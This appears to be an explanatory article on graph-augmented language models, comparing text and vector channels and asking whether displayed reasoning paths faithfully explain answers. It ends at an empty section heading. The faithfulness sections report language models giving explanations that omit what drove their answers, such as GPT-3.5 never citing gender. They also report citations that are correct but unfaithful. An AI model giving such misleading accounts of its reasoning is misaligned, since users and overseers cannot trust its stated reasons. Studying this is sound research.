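# Do visible reasoning paths make graph-augmented language models more interpretable?

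## How a graph reaches a language model, as text or as vectors

A graph-augmented language model answers questions with help from a knowledge graph, an outside store of facts arranged as a graph. Language models such as GPT-4 and Llama learn from very large collections of text. What a model retains, its *parametric memory*, has gaps and goes out of date, and models often fill a gap with a fluent wrong answer. One common remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software looks up material relevant to the question and gives it to the model along with the question. Most RAG systems retrieve passages of ordinary text, while graph-augmented systems retrieve facts from a knowledge graph.

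A graph's facts can reach the model as text or as vectors. A program can write them out as words in the prompt, which a person can also read. Or a second neural network can compress them into a vector, a list of numbers that goes straight into the model's input and that people can't read. Some systems do both at once.

### Triples, hops and paths

Kau, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, define a knowledge graph as a directed, labelled graph whose nodes represent entities or concepts and whose edges represent the relationships between them. Each fact is a *triple* of the form (entity, relation, entity). Mavromatis and Karypis (2024), in *GNN-RAG*, use a small example:

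Jamaica → language_spoken → English

This one triple is enough to answer "Which language do Jamaican people speak?" A slightly harder question needs two. Suppose someone asks what language people speak in the country whose capital is Kingston. The answer now depends on a chain:

Kingston → capital_of → Jamaica → language_spoken → English

Each link in the chain is a *hop*, and the whole chain, from an entity in the question to a proposed answer, is a *reasoning path*. In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) distinguish the reasoning path from the *relation path*, which is only the sequence of relations (capital_of → language_spoken). The same relation path can start from Lima or Oslo, and it becomes a reasoning path once a search of the graph fills in the entities.

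Questions like this are common in the standard benchmarks. Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) has 34,699 questions that need up to four hops. One example is "What languages do people speak in the country that contains Nord-Ouest Department?" The other standard benchmark, WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), has 4,737 questions that need at most two hops. Both draw their answers from Freebase, a knowledge graph with about 88 million entities and 126 million triples.

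No system can give all of that to a language model. Even the part of the graph near a question is large. *G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) started from the facts within two hops of the entities in each WebQSP question, which averaged about 1,371 nodes and 4,252 edges. Writing out one such graph took roughly 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A selection step cut this to about 18 nodes and 610 tokens. The selected part is called the *retrieved subgraph*, and every system described below has some way of choosing it.

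### Passing the facts as words

In the *text channel*, a program converts the retrieved facts into words and places them in the prompt. With the template that Mavromatis and Karypis use, the prompt for the Kingston question would look like this:

```
Based on the reasoning paths, please answer the given question.
Reasoning Paths: Kingston → capital_of → Jamaica → language_spoken → English
Question: What language do people speak in the country whose capital is Kingston?
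```

When a graph is written out as text, the model answers it like any other prompt. This approach therefore works with models that outsiders can reach only through a text interface. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ran its system on ChatGPT and GPT-4 without training anything.

Text does not have to take the form of a path, however. He and colleagues write the subgraph as two lists, much like a spreadsheet file. For the Kingston question the lists would be:

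```
node_id,node_attr
0,kingston
1,jamaica
2,english
src,edge_attr,dst
0,capital_of,1
1,language_spoken,2
```

The facts are the same, and a reader can reconstruct the chain from the numbers. This is easy with three nodes but takes some work with 18 nodes and no marked route from question to answer.

The choice of wording can also affect accuracy. Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to compare three formats on 1,000 questions each from WebQSP and CWQ. On WebQSP, the model answered 76.2% of questions correctly when given facts as triples, 73.2% as sequences and 73.0% as full sentences. On CWQ, the three formats were within two percentage points of one another. Converting triples into sentences can also introduce errors, even though sentences seem the easiest format to read. In the researchers' own example, (Canberra, capital of, Australia) becomes "The capital of Canberra is Australia", which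 reverses the fact.

### Passing the facts as a vector

The alternative uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that each represent a word, an entity or a whole passage. Training usually gives similar items similar vectors. To turn a subgraph into a vector, most systems use a *graph neural network*, which operates on nodes and edges rather than on a sequence of words. *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026) identifies message passing as the core mechanism of these networks. In each round of message passing, every node updates its vector by combining it with information from its neighbours.

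In the Kingston example, each of the three nodes begins with one embedding. After one round, Jamaica's vector reflects its two neighbours, Kingston and English. After a second round, Kingston's vector also contains some information about English, provided that messages travel in both directions along a link. The system then combines the node vectors into one, typically by averaging them, and another small network converts the result to the size that the language model expects. A network that turns a graph into a vector in this way is called a *graph encoder*, and the resulting vector is called a *graph token* because it occupies a position in the input where a word would otherwise go.

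Tian, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Prompting with Large Language Models*, built a system that passes the graph in this form alone. In a system of this kind, the input for the Kingston question would be:

```
[one vector, computed from the Kingston–Jamaica–English subgraph]
Question: What language do people speak in the country whose capital is Kingston?
```

The words "Jamaica" and "English" do not appear in the input. If the model answers "English", it drew on either the vector or its parametric memory, and a person reading the input cannot tell which.

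Written paths become vectors too. The first layer of a language model replaces each token with an embedding from a fixed table. In Llama2-7B, the model that He and colleagues used, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. Anyone who has the table can look up which token an embedding stands for. An encoder computes each graph token, however, and the result need not match any entry in the vocabulary. Researchers call this kind of input a *soft prompt*, and a text input a *hard prompt*. Using a soft prompt requires direct access to the model's input layer, and training the encoder usually requires sending error signals back through the language model. This is partly why work on graph tokens has relied on open models of modest size.

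*On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes two limitations of text that are reasons to choose the vector despite these drawbacks. Written facts use more tokens as more of the graph is included, and writing forces an order onto facts that have none.

Some early evidence also suggested that written facts could hurt performance. Tian and colleagues tested FLAN-T5, a Google model, on six sets of commonsense and biomedical questions. The 3-billion-parameter version averaged 64.5% with no graph. Adding written triples from within two hops to its prompt lowered the average to 58.4%, while the graph token raised it to 74.4%. The 11-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. However, the researchers trained the graph encoder on each task and used the written triples without any training, so the results don't cleanly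 compare words with vectors.

Stronger models have made better use of text. Sun and colleagues found that, compared with step-by-step reasoning without a graph, written paths raised accuracy on WebQSP from 62.2% to 76.2% for ChatGPT and from 67.3% to 82.6% for GPT-4. Accuracy alone therefore does not rule out either text or vectors, and the case for showing paths needs a reason other than accuracy.

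### Three places where evidence can be hidden

A system that gives the model evidence as text rather than as vectors can still be opaque. It may not reveal how it selected the evidence, or it may not show the evidence to the user.

The first step is to select part of the graph. G-Retriever converts the question and every node and edge into embeddings, ranks the nodes and edges by their similarity to the question, and joins the top few into a connected subgraph. The only available explanation for including a link such as language_spoken is its similarity score. Graph Neural Prompting, the system by Tian and colleagues, uses a much simpler rule: it matches words in the question and the answer options to entities in the graph, then takes everything within two hops. Anyone could repeat this by hand, but the result includes a lot of irrelevant material.

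Other systems fall in between. In Think-on-Graph, the language model explores the graph, scoring the candidate relations and entities at each hop. This leaves a log of which links the model kept, but no explanation of its scores. In GNN-RAG, a graph neural network scores the entities in a large subgraph as possible answers, and a program then extracts the shortest paths from the question's entities to the top candidates. The path from Kingston to English would be readable, but it would lead to an answer the network had already picked, without showing how the network picked it.

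What to show the user is a separate decision. Sun et al. note that Think-on-Graph's paths can be shown to users, and describe a case in which this helped. The system gave a wrong answer when asked about the spring training stadium of a baseball mascot's team, but a user could have followed the path back to an outdated triple and corrected it. He et al. likewise propose returning the retrieved subgraph to the user.

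A third option is to have the model explain the paths in its prompt, as Luo and colleagues do with a fine-tuned Llama2 model. The explanation is new text, and it can be wrong even when the answer is right. In one of their examples, the model correctly answers that Louisiana is in the Central Time Zone, but its explanation places Louisiana inside Alexandria, a city in the state, and puts the entire United States in that time zone.

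These three choices vary independently. GNN-RAG selects with a neural network but passes written paths, while Graph Neural Prompting selects with a simple rule but passes an unreadable vector. Some systems that build a graph from a collection of documents also combine vectors and text. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) lists several, including one from Microsoft, that use an embedding of the question for retrieval and then pass literal text to the model.

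G-Retriever gives the language model the graph as both text and a vector. Its input is a graph token, followed by the written subgraph and then the question. Di Francesco and colleagues observe that a correct answer alone doesn't show whether such a system relied on the token, the text or both. A user who reads the written subgraph sees only part of the input and can't tell how much the rest contributed.

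The display can contain evidence that the model never received in readable form. Tian and colleagues illustrated their system by drawing the subgraphs retrieved for two test questions. One question asked for the best way to guess a baby's eye color, and the drawing links "babies" to "family", "record" and "genealogy", words that all appear in the correct option. The language model received only a vector that an encoder computed from this subgraph. Although the drawing looks like an explanation, it shows only the encoder's input, so readers can't tell from it what information the vector carried.

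The table below compares five systems on these three dimensions. The last column lists what each design allows a developer to show users, though the developer can choose to show less.

| System | How it selects facts | How it passes them to the model | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph, by Sun and colleagues | The language model explores the graph hop by hop | Words | The written paths |
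| Reasoning on Graphs, by Luo and colleagues | The language model proposes relation paths, and a search finds the matching facts | Words | The written paths and, on request, an explanation by the model |
| GNN-RAG, by Mavromatis and Karypis | A graph neural network scores possible answers, and a program finds the shortest paths to them | Words | The written paths |
| G-Retriever, by He and colleagues | Embedding similarity, followed by a step that connects the pieces | Words and a vector | The retrieved subgraph |
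| Graph Neural Prompting, by Tian and colleagues | Everything within two hops of the matched entities | A vector | The answer, or a drawing of the encoder's input |

The question is whether systems that pass readable paths are more interpretable than systems that pass vectors. A user can check a path in the prompt, but its presence doesn't show that the model used it to produce the answer. A model that receives the Kingston path and answers "English" may have followed both hops, or it may have ignored them and recalled the language of Jamaica from training, where most language models pick up facts of this kind.

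## What "interpretable" means here, and the argument for showing paths

People who call a system interpretable may mean that they can read what it displays, that the displayed facts are true, that the display makes the answer convincing, or that the display describes what the model actually did. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. The question "What language do people speak in the country whose capital is Kingston?" is enough to show the differences.

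### Five properties of a reasoning path

A path is *legible* if a person can read it, which doesn't make it true. A language model could write this one:

Kingston → capital_of → Barbados → language_spoken → English

The path is easy to follow and ends at a correct answer. But Kingston is not the capital of Barbados, and an accurate knowledge graph does not contain that triple.

A path is *grounded* if every triple in it is in the knowledge graph, which a program can check by looking up each one. Suppose that the graph also holds facts about musicians:

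Kingston → former_home_of → Bob Marley → sang_in → English

This path is grounded, and it runs from the question's entity to the correct answer. A *supporting* path is one whose facts, if true, establish the answer. This path isn't supporting, because where a singer lived and what language he sang in don't establish what people speak in a country. The way researchers train these systems can lead to paths that are grounded but not supporting. Luo and colleagues, in *Reasoning on Graphs*, treat any path that connects a question's entity to the known answer as valid, and use the shortest ones as training examples. The Bob Marley path is as short as the one through Jamaica, so it would qualify as a training example.

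A path can also support its answer without convincing anyone:

Kingston → capital_of → Jamaica → language_spoken → Jamaican Patois

Most Jamaicans speak Patois, an English-based creole, so this answer is also correct. A reader who learned at school that Jamaica is an English-speaking country may still reject it. The path is not *plausible* to that reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

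That leaves the original path:

Kingston → capital_of → Jamaica → language_spoken → English

The path is legible and grounded, it supports the answer, and most readers would find it convincing. But if the model ignored it and recalled the answer from training, the path is not a *faithful* explanation of that answer.

A path can be faithful without supporting the answer. A model might take "English" from the Bob Marley path, and showing that path would then be a faithful account of a poor inference. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines faithfulness more narrowly. It calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The Bob Marley path would fail that definition for lack of support. Keeping support and faithfulness separate is more useful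 for debugging, because a developer needs to see the poor inference to fix it.

Work on knowledge graphs often uses "faithful" in yet another sense, to mean grounded in the graph. In *Reasoning on Graphs*, a relation path is a "faithful plan" if it is grounded in the graph, and the researchers measured faithfulness by how many of the correct answers the retrieved paths reached. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) promise "zero hallucination", which they define as generated paths being fully grounded in the graph. In their system, a second, general-purpose language model reads several grounded paths and writes the final answer, and the guarantee doesn't cover how that model uses them.

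### Why a convincing explanation is not enough

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

Language models do produce explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates, a man and a woman, was more qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. If the explanations had been faithful, the model would have kept choosing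 the same candidate, who was now a man. Instead it chose the woman 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as a correlation, so an explanation is more faithful the more it mentions the things that change the answer and leaves out the things that don't.

Reading an explanation more carefully can't show whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model.

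An explanation can help people without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A study in which users do better with paths would therefore show that the paths are useful without showing that they are faithful.

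Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so some input will always expose a mismatch between the two. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which questions.

### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

Showing a path may seem to avoid these problems, because the path is part of the system and nobody has to reconstruct it later. This argument relies on a distinction in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, between models that are interpretable by design and black boxes that a separate method explains afterwards. An interpretable model has a restricted form that people can follow. One of Rudin's examples consists entirely of three if-then rules about age and past crimes, and it predicts reoffending as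 accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes more than 130 factors.

Rudin argues that an explanation added after a model is built can't match the model everywhere, since a perfect match would make the model unnecessary. Such an explanation can also reproduce the model's predictions while using different information. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American data, so a rule based on race could match the predictions of a model that never used race.

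A system that shows paths can be partly interpretable by design and partly a black box. Suppose a program follows capital_of from Kingston, then language_spoken from Jamaica, and returns whatever it finds. That program is interpretable by design, because the path is the computation. If a language model then reads the path and writes the answer, the path is only an input to a black box. Rudin makes a similar point about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps didn't show how the network used the highlighted parts. Likewise, a path in a prompt shows what the model received but not how the model used it.

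The design still has some merit. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) regard a model as inherently faithful if one part selects a snippet of text and a separate part sees only that snippet. By the same logic, a language model that receives only a question and a path can't have used any other fact from the graph. But it also has its parametric memory, which no selection step can remove. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Researchers gave that label to attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a model draws on each word, until tests cast doubt on it.

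### Measuring whether the model used the evidence

ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Comparing a model's chosen evidence with the human markings tests plausibility. To test faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures based on changing the input. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it has the full input *x*, and let *r* be the evidence in question. Then:

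comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the model's answer when the evidence is removed, so a high score suggests that the evidence mattered. Sufficiency is the fall when only the evidence is kept, so a low score is better. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident without the evidence it supposedly relied on.

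To apply these measures to a path, imagine a prompt that contains a question, one path and some other retrieved facts. The question stays in every version. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Invented case A | Invented case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the full prompt | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability without the path | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Probability with the path alone | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.55 | 0.02 |
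| Sufficiency | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In case A, the model loses most of its confidence when the path is removed and regains nearly all of it when given only the path, as we would expect if it relied on the path. In case B, neither change makes much difference. The model is almost as confident without the path, which suggests that it answered from parametric memory.

Sufficiency alone would be misleading here. Case B has the better score, but its path seems sufficient only because the model needs no evidence at all. One remedy is to run the question by itself. If the probability in case B is still 0.84 with only the question, the path adds just 0.01. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, build this baseline into their own versions of the two measures. They use accuracy rather than probability, and express each result as a share of the improvement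 from no context to full context.

A second baseline is to remove something at random, because any damage to a prompt can lower a model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues did this with a classifier built on BERT, an early Google language model, and a dataset of 2,000 film reviews. Removing the words that a post-hoc attribution method ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words, averaged over several amounts of removed text. The equivalent for paths would be to remove an unrelated path of the same length.

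Tests that erase parts of an input also tend to assume that each part contributes independently, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. But the hops of a path depend on each other. A model that can't connect Kingston with Jamaica gets little help on the Kingston question from "Jamaica → language_spoken → English", so scoring one hop at a time could credit both hops with the same effect. DeYoung and colleagues themselves say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

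### When the same fact is available twice

Even with good baselines, case B doesn't prove that the model ignored the path. The fact that Jamaicans speak English may be in both the prompt and the model's memory, and removing it from the prompt leaves it in memory.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the definition of causation behind most such tests. Under that definition, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis, an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. When two causes are each enough on their own, the event depends on neither, so a test that removes one at a time will miss both. A lamp with two power supplies stays lit when someone unplugs either one, but the unplugged supply may still have been providing power. The second supply might also be a backup generator that starts only when the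 mains fails. Unplugging the mains would then leave the lamp lit even though the mains had been providing all the power. A model's memory could act as either the second active supply or the backup.

Trinh and colleagues tested how badly this affects attribution methods, which score each part of a prompt by its contribution to the answer. They fine-tuned three open models (LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) on a collection of cybersecurity texts to control what each had learned. Their prompts for 1,987 questions each mixed three passages from those texts with three that the fine-tuning had left out. A method that measured each passage's real contribution should have ranked the passages in much the same order before and after fine-tuning. The rankings agreed poorly, with scores between 0.34 and 0.56 for four methods, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When the researchers adapted the scores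 to identify which passages the model had already learned, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score can therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its contents.

Some evidence suggests that models read facts from the prompt even when they already know them. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used training examples whose answers could come only from the prompt or only from the model's memory. They then tested the probe on reading-comprehension questions that a model could answer from either source, and it classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the prompt. For answers like these, a removal test could show almost no effect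 even though the model had been using the text.

The 87.1% may be too high, though. When Brink and colleagues put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, the probe's score fell to 0.724, so the probe was responding partly to the mere presence of the answer. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a small drop as proof that the model answered from memory.

Changing a fact instead of removing it avoids the duplication. If the prompt gives Jamaica's language as Dutch and the model answers "Dutch", the answer must have come from the prompt. But Brink and colleagues object that such tests measure how a model resolves a conflict between its sources, which may differ from what it does when they agree. A model might use the path when it gives "English" but ignore it when it gives "Dutch". Because removal and replacement tests each miss something, a claim about whether a model relies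 on paths is stronger when both support it.

### The argument for showing paths

*Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs via LLM Planning* (2025) gives an optimistic version of the case for paths. After experiments on a small graph of facts about films, that paper credits the gain in accuracy from working within a graph to the fact that "every hop is verifiable". Verifiable hops are valuable, but they don't by themselves make a system more interpretable than one that passes vectors. That conclusion needs six premises:

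1. The path is in the graph.
2. The path supports the answer.
3. The answer depends on the path.
4. Nothing that the system left out of the display mattered.
5. A reader can use the path.
6. A system that passes vectors cannot offer the same by other means.

It is easy to check whether a path is in the graph, because a single missing triple shows that it is not. A language model that restates its reasoning can invent triples, while a program that copies them from a search result is very unlikely to. In their work on graph-constrained reasoning, Luo and colleagues cite an analysis that put hallucination errors in the earlier *Reasoning on Graphs* system at 33%. Even a path that is in the graph can be false if the graph is wrong or out of date.

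Checking whether the path supports the answer takes more judgement, because someone has to compare its relations with the question. Paths that reach the right answer by an irrelevant route would be evidence against this premise. Wallat and colleagues describe the same failure with documents: a model that can already name the capital of Germany might cite a page about Berlin's nightlife just because the word "Berlin" appears on it. A benchmark that scores only final answers would not detect this problem.

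If these two premises hold and the reader understands the path, the reader can check the answer. Someone who only wants to know whether "English" is right doesn't need to know where the model got it. But someone who wants to predict the model's next mistake, or correct this one by editing the graph, needs the answer to depend on the path. If answers stay the same when researchers remove or alter the path, with controls for facts the model already knows, that would be evidence that they don't depend on it. Readers can't tell from the displayed path alone, because a model can produce the same text whether it used a source or added it afterwards. Wallat and colleagues found that correct citations can be unfaithful.

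An answer can depend on both a path and something else. Luo and colleagues give an example in *Reasoning on Graphs*, though they present it as a success. The question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The system retrieved two paths with identical relations, one ending at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium. The model chose Busch Stadium, the expected answer, and its explanation showed only that path. Since the relations were identical, the choice must have depended on something the explanation left out, perhaps the model's memory of the two stadiums. More generally, the premise that only the displayed path mattered is false if researchers can change the answer while keeping that path fixed, by altering another input such as a graph token or a fact that the user never sees.

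Only studies with people can show whether readers can use a path. Such studies would count against paths if readers who saw them caught no more errors than readers who didn't, or if the paths made readers trust wrong answers. Layout may matter as well as content. *Graphionale* (2026), a study of how diagrams of a model's reasoning affect decisions, notes that systems usually present such reasoning as dense text, which hides its multi-hop structure and makes it harder to inspect.

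The last premise makes the argument a comparison, because paths have no advantage if vector systems can also do everything that supporters hope paths will do. Developers can delete a triple from the subgraph before the encoder runs and see whether the answer changes, which is the same removal test they can use on text. If an encoder simply adds up contributions from separate parts of the graph, they can even calculate each part's exact share of the vector. A method would count against the premise if, rather than just drawing the encoder's input, it recovered from a graph token the facts that shaped the answer, in a form people can read, and did as well as written paths on the same tests of faithfulness.

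## How systems that show reasoning paths work

Systems differ in how closely the path they show is tied to the answer. In the loosest design, the path is text that a language model reads before it answers. In the tightest, the path is a database query whose result is the answer. Between these extremes, some systems show a log of the model's search through the graph, and others let the model write only paths that exist in the graph. In all of these designs, a neural network makes some choices that the path doesn't explain.

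### The path as text in the prompt

*Reasoning on Graphs*, the 2023 system by Luo and colleagues, starts with a plan. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters reads the question and proposes relation paths that might lead to the answer. For the Kingston question, a good plan would be capital_of → language_spoken. A program then searches the graph for entities that fit the plan, and the model reads the resulting reasoning paths and writes an answer. The researchers express this as a probability:

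P(*a* | *q*, *G*) = Σ P(*z* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *z*, *G*), summed over all relation paths *z*

Here *q* is the question, *G* is the graph and *a* is the answer. The first factor is the probability that the model proposes the relation path *z*. The second is the probability that it gives the answer *a* after reading what *z* retrieves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the plan capital_of → language_spoken and 0.3 to former_home_of → sang_in, the Bob Marley route. If these plans lead to "English" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the total for "English" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. The Bob Marley route contributes 0.24 of that, even though it doesn't support the answer. In practice, the system approximates the sum by taking the three most probable plans and putting every path they retrieve into one prompt.

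The first factor doesn't contain *G*, because the model plans without access to the graph. It learned from 216,006 training examples which relations Freebase contains, but it can still propose a chain of relations that isn't in the graph, and the search then finds nothing.

The search is the only part that a user can check completely, because anyone with the same graph and plan would get the same paths. The program puts the question's entities in a queue, takes one out, and follows only the links whose label matches the next relation in the plan. It returns each extended path to the queue until the path is as long as the plan. If the plan were capital_of followed by language_spoken, the program would go from Kingston to Jamaica and then to English.

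The answering step is opaque, and it strongly affects precision, the share of returned answers that are correct. When Luo and colleagues returned the entity at the end of every retrieved path, without letting the model choose among them, precision was 47% on WebQSP and 19% on CWQ. When the model chose, precision rose to 75% and 58%. The model therefore rejects many of the paths in its prompt, and the paths don't show why.

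The system can also write an explanation, but its training gives little reason to think the explanation describes its actual reasoning. The researchers gave ChatGPT 2,000 questions with their paths and correct answers, asked it to write explanations, and trained their own model on those explanations.

GNN-RAG, by Mavromatis and Karypis, finds candidate answers first and then the paths to them. A graph neural network scores the candidates by passing messages between neighbouring entities, weighting each message by how well the relation matches the question. On the Kingston question, a message along language_spoken should count for more than one along former_home_of. After three rounds, the network gives every entity a probability of being an answer, and a program finds the shortest paths to the most probable ones.

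A user can look up these paths in the graph, but they don't record how the network computed its scores. The score for "English" combines messages from all of its neighbours, over every route of up to three hops, but the user sees only the shortest ones. A practical reason to accept this is that, on two-hop WebQSP questions, the network's paths reached a correct answer 88.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the planner in *Reasoning on Graphs*. The planner did better on one-hop questions, with 87.1% against 82.4%.

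Both teams fine-tuned the answering model on paths that end at correct answers. A model could do well on such examples by copying the last entity in a path and making little use of the relations. Its answers would then depend on the paths, but only slightly on the relations that a reader would assume it had followed.

### The path as a record of the model's search

In Think-on-Graph, the language model itself chooses the route through the graph. Sun and colleagues use *beam search*, which explores several routes at once and keeps only the best few at each hop. Their system keeps three routes and goes at most three hops deep, and the path records the choices that were kept.

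In the running example, the question is which party has the majority in the country where Canberra is located. A program lists all the relations attached to Canberra, and the model keeps three: capital of, country and territory. The program looks up the entities these relations lead to, Australia and the Australian Capital Territory, and the model scores them. The model then judges whether the paths contain enough information to answer the question. If they don't, the search continues from the entities the model kept. Each hop can take six calls to the model for pruning and one for the judgement, so three hops and a final answer take up to 22 calls.

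The graph in this example has no "majority party" relation. The search finds Australia → prime minister → Anthony Albanese, and the model supplies Albanese's party from memory. A user can check every triple in the path, but the path doesn't include his party, which decides the answer. If the search reaches its depth limit without finding enough information, the model answers entirely from memory, so the explored paths don't explain the answer.

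The model's scores are opaque too. Sun and colleagues tried replacing them with BM25, a standard formula for comparing the words in two texts, which a person could work through by hand. Accuracy with ChatGPT fell from 76.2% to 58.7% on 1,000 WebQSP questions, and from 58.8% to 51.4% on 1,000 CWQ questions. Much of the system's accuracy therefore comes from judgements that are recorded in the log without an explanation.

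The choice of entities seems to matter less than the choice of relations. One variant let the model choose relations but continued from a random sample of entities, and it scored 75.1% and 59.2% on the same two sets. The researchers reason that entities at the end of the same relation tend to be of the same type and have similar links. Reading meaning into the particular entities in a log is therefore risky.

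Accuracy fell sharply, to 46.1% on WebQSP and 30.1% on CWQ, when the system kept only its best path at each hop. An interface that showed one path for simplicity could leave out much of what the system needed.

According to *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025), a later system, Think-on-Graph 2.0, also retrieves text related to the question's entities, and the model considers that text when judging whether it can answer. The graph path is therefore only part of the evidence.

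*Paths-over-Graph* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looks for whole paths instead of building them one hop at a time. The language model first writes a plan that puts the question's entities in order and predicts how far away the answer is. A program then finds paths that pass through all of those entities. A small embedding model keeps the 80 paths most similar to the plan, and the language model picks three of them.

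If those three aren't enough, the language model predicts possible answers, and the program searches for paths that connect each prediction to the question's entities. This can catch a wrong guess, since the graph may contain no suitable path. But when the program does find a path, it has fitted that path to an answer the model had already proposed. The path looks the same as one from the first round, so a user would need to know which round produced it.

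The model also condenses the chosen paths, then answers from this text it wrote itself. In a test with GPT-3.5 on 500 CWQ questions, condensing the paths raised accuracy from 74.7% to 81.4%. The model is instructed to extract the relevant triples, but it may copy them incorrectly, so a user would need to compare the condensed paths with the originals to check the evidence.

### The path as a limit on what the model can write

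A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo and colleagues use the graph to rule out some of those tokens. A program first collects every path within two hops of the question's entities and stores them in a *trie*, a tree in which paths that begin the same way share a branch. While the model writes a path, the program multiplies the probability of each possible next token by a factor *C*:

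P(*w*ᵢ | *q*, *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁) × *C*(*w*₁ … *w*ᵢ)

The factor is 1 if the tokens so far, including the new one, are the beginning of a path in the trie. Otherwise it is 0, and the model can't write that token.

On the Kingston question, the model could no longer write Kingston → capital_of → Barbados, because the only branch after capital_of leads to Jamaica. It could still write the Bob Marley path, which is also in the graph.

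*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) applies a similar constraint without listing every path. The model first chooses one of the triples that contain the question's entity, and the program then updates the set of triples it may choose from next. The model explores several chains of triples in parallel and ranks them by adding up the scores it gave their triples.

With the constraint in place, every path was in the graph for the questions that Luo and colleagues' system answered correctly. When they removed the constraint, the share of CWQ questions answered correctly hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that was in the graph. On WebQSP, both measures fell substantially.

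The CWQ result casts doubt on treating the path as the reason for the answer. About half of the unconstrained model's correct answers followed a path that wasn't in the graph. In one of the researchers' examples, the model was asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the constraint, it wrote a path giving his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". With the constraint, it wrote a path leading to Mobile and gave the same answer. The model evidently didn't need a correct path to answer this question.

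A path in the graph can also fail to support the answer. Another example asks for the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson. The constrained system goes from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to his other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right, but two people who have a child together aren't necessarily married. The researchers present this as faithful reasoning, as they define it.

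The constraint applies only to the path, after which the model writes a candidate answer freely. The second model then chooses among ten paths and their candidate answers. Without the second model, precision on CWQ dropped from 61.1% to 32.8%. A user can look up every triple in the ten paths, but can't see why the second model chose some paths over others.

The two-hop limit causes a separate problem, because the trie may not contain the full chain for questions that need three hops or more. When the full chain is missing, the model has to write a shorter path that is true but incomplete. *Reasoning on Graphs* reports that about 21% of CWQ questions need at least three hops.

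Because the trie is separate from the model, developers can replace it with one built from another graph. Luo and colleagues did this with a medical knowledge graph, without further training. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 64% to 66% for ChatGPT and from 75% to 79% for GPT-4o-mini. ChatGPT made a larger gain, seven points, on general questions about Freebase. The new trie still guarantees that paths are in the graph, but not that the model picks useful ones. The researchers suggest that specialised graphs need knowledge that the model lacks.

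### The path as a query

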